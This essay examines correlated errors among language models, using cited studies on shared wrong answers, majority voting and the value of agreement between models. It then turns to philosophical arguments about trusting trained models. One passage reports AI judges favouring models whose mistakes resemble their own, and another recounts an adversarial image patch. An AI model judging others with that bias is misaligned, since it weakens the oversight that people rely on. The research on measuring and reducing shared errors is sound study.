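*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did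 accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong options tempt almost anybody. Accuracy also complicates the picture, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore calculated

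similarity = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *O* is how often two models agree and *E* is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had models judge whether other models' answers were right. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate.

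Those models are old by now, but newer ones also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3 per cent, so pairwise measurements can understate the risk that all the models fail at once. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 problems may also have had a faulty answer key, as several did in the physics test.

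Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong, and it can fail even when some are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not show which one.

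*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

votes. For nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.391 this comes to 2.18. On 51 of about 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

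Models' errors are also correlated in estimates and forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. If their biases had been independent, averaging the estimates should have cut the bias to about a quarter, but it did not reduce it. The researchers suspected that 5.5 per cent of the answers in their key were wrong, but removing those hardly changed the result. They mention shared knowledge from similar text and the way the questions were written as possible causes.

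The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* made forecasting errors with an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 on the clean questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all good forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures come from earlier research on different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

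### What agreement is worth

How much a second model adds depends on how accurate it is and on how far its errors overlap with the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

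*pq* + *r* √(*p*(1 − *p*)) √(*q*(1 − *q*))

If two models accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims respectively, and their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims would get past both. That share could be as high as 5 per cent if the first model also accepted every false claim that the second did.

The table applies the formula to two models that each accept 10 per cent of false claims and, for simplicity, every true one. When one of these models accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by 10.

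| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Both accept a claim: odds of truth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second model therefore strengthens the evidence by a factor of 2.7, while an independent one would strengthen it tenfold. The second model is still useful, but it justifies much less confidence than people might feel on hearing the same answer twice. Further models of the same kind would add less and less, as with the telescopes that might share a fault.

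Pairing models from different makers did little to reduce the overlap in the false claims they accepted when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. They used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether a claim was true. With one kind of classifier, pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

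*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports more success with a different measure. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well pairs of answers compressed together, as a computer compresses files. Answers that share a lot of structure compress better together than apart. They then chose groups of five models whose writing differed most by this measure. By majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but most of the errors remain.

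People can also find some shared errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues took pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, and asked models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share that error. But this check misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

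Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement, because if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers translating software who accepted a faulty translation and discovered the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and got a different result. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on three standard tests, measures of a second model's disagreement with an answer flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

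All these figures come from questions with known answers. They may not hold for open questions, where the correlation may well be higher. Before 2026, several models asked about the Exponential Time Hypothesis would probably have given the same answer, that it was true, because most experts thought so. Treating those answers as separate evidence would have meant counting the same experts several times.

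### Instrument, expert or neither

Philosophers disagree about whether a trained model needs new standards of trust. Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, argues that the standards for scientific instruments are enough. Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance, in which scientists put a protein in a strong magnetic field, disturb its atomic nuclei with radio pulses and work out distances between atoms from the signals the nuclei give off. Nobody can perceive any of this directly. Scientists trust the method because they have a theory of how it works, repeated experiments give the same results, and those results match those of X-ray crystallography, which has different sources of error.

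Her strongest argument is that AI isn't uniquely opaque. Scientists can break down how any instrument works into smaller and smaller steps, but eventually they run out of theory and have only an input and an output. At that point they rely on the results being stable, and they can do the same for a trained model. She points out that computer scientists already accept this standard, since they spoke of a crisis when they could not reproduce one another's results.

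Mitchell defends the standards without claiming that any particular AI system meets them. Language models often do badly by her criteria. The theory of how they learn explains how their stored numbers came about but not what those numbers do. Measurements of the errors that models share show that agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between magnetic resonance and X-rays.

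Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, doubts that the old safeguards are enough for instruments that learn. An ordinary thermometer has a fixed relation between temperature and reading, and scientists calibrate it against a standard. In a trained instrument, the relation itself depends partly on the data. Calibration may therefore hold only for data like those used to calibrate it, and the readings can look just as dependable when the data change. Two systems with the same name may also have learned from different data, so if one fails to reproduce the other's result, the cause may be their training rather than the experiment. Žliobaitė still wants scientists to calibrate and replicate, but they also need to know what assumptions the training built in.

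Duede goes further and argues that the reliability of deep learning, the kind of training behind both AlphaFold and language models, is of a new kind. He considers the familiar reasons for trust and finds that none of them fits:

- A thermometer or telescope works through a physical process that connects it to the thing observed. People could trust early telescopes without understanding optics, once they had established the conditions in which the instruments worked consistently. A trained model is a mathematical function, and no such process connects its answer to the world.
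- A computer simulation has no such connection either, but scientists know the principles it applies and when those principles hold. Nobody can read comparable principles from a trained model's numbers.
- An expert has reasons that other experts can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can inspect the proof. Even if a trained model had reasons, nobody could inspect them.

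Duede thinks trust in these models can be justified, partly by new methods of experimenting on them.

The star discs suggest that Duede gives physical processes slightly too much credit, since Riccioli's telescope was physically connected to Sirius and still showed a false disc. Knowing the limits matters most, and Duede's argument is strongest where it explains why a trained model's limits are so hard to find. His comparison with experts has also become dated since 2022, because language models now write out proofs and derivations that people can examine whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. The comparison works fairly well for such answers, but it fails for a bare forecast or a preference between proposals, or when the stated reasons are too weak to settle the question.

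Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, examines scientists' trust in the people behind their instruments. Scientists constantly depend on work they couldn't check themselves, and many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because they can trust colleagues who are answerable for it. On this view, a scientist who uses an instrument without understanding it is trusting the people who designed and built it. An opaque AI system breaks this chain of trust because even its developers don't fully understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take informed responsibility for the judgements built into those results, such as which kind of error is worse.

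As an example of what can go wrong, Koskinen describes a small printed patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues in 2018. When they placed it in a scene, image-recognition programs reported a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. It wasn't entirely clear why the patch worked.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already argued that scientists may rely on a computation they can't follow if they have tested it thoroughly and it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen accepts that this describes what scientists do, but objects that their view replaces trust in a responsible person with mere reliance on a thing.

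Koskinen requires that somebody understand the instrument, which is a stricter standard than early observers met. Nobody in 1610 could fully explain how a telescope worked, and Galileo could answer only for how he had made and tested his. A developer can likewise take responsibility for how it trained and tested a language model. But Durán and Formanek's reply helps least on open questions, which are Koskinen's greatest worry, because users have no reliable record to go on there.

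Bell suggests a more practical approach. Language models probably have no intentions, so they can't literally testify, but people can reason about them as if they were human witnesses, as long as the two are similar in ways that are relevant to the question. A user could then ask the questions one would ask about a witness, such as how they came to know something, whether they gain by pleasing the listener, and whether other witnesses got the story from the same source.
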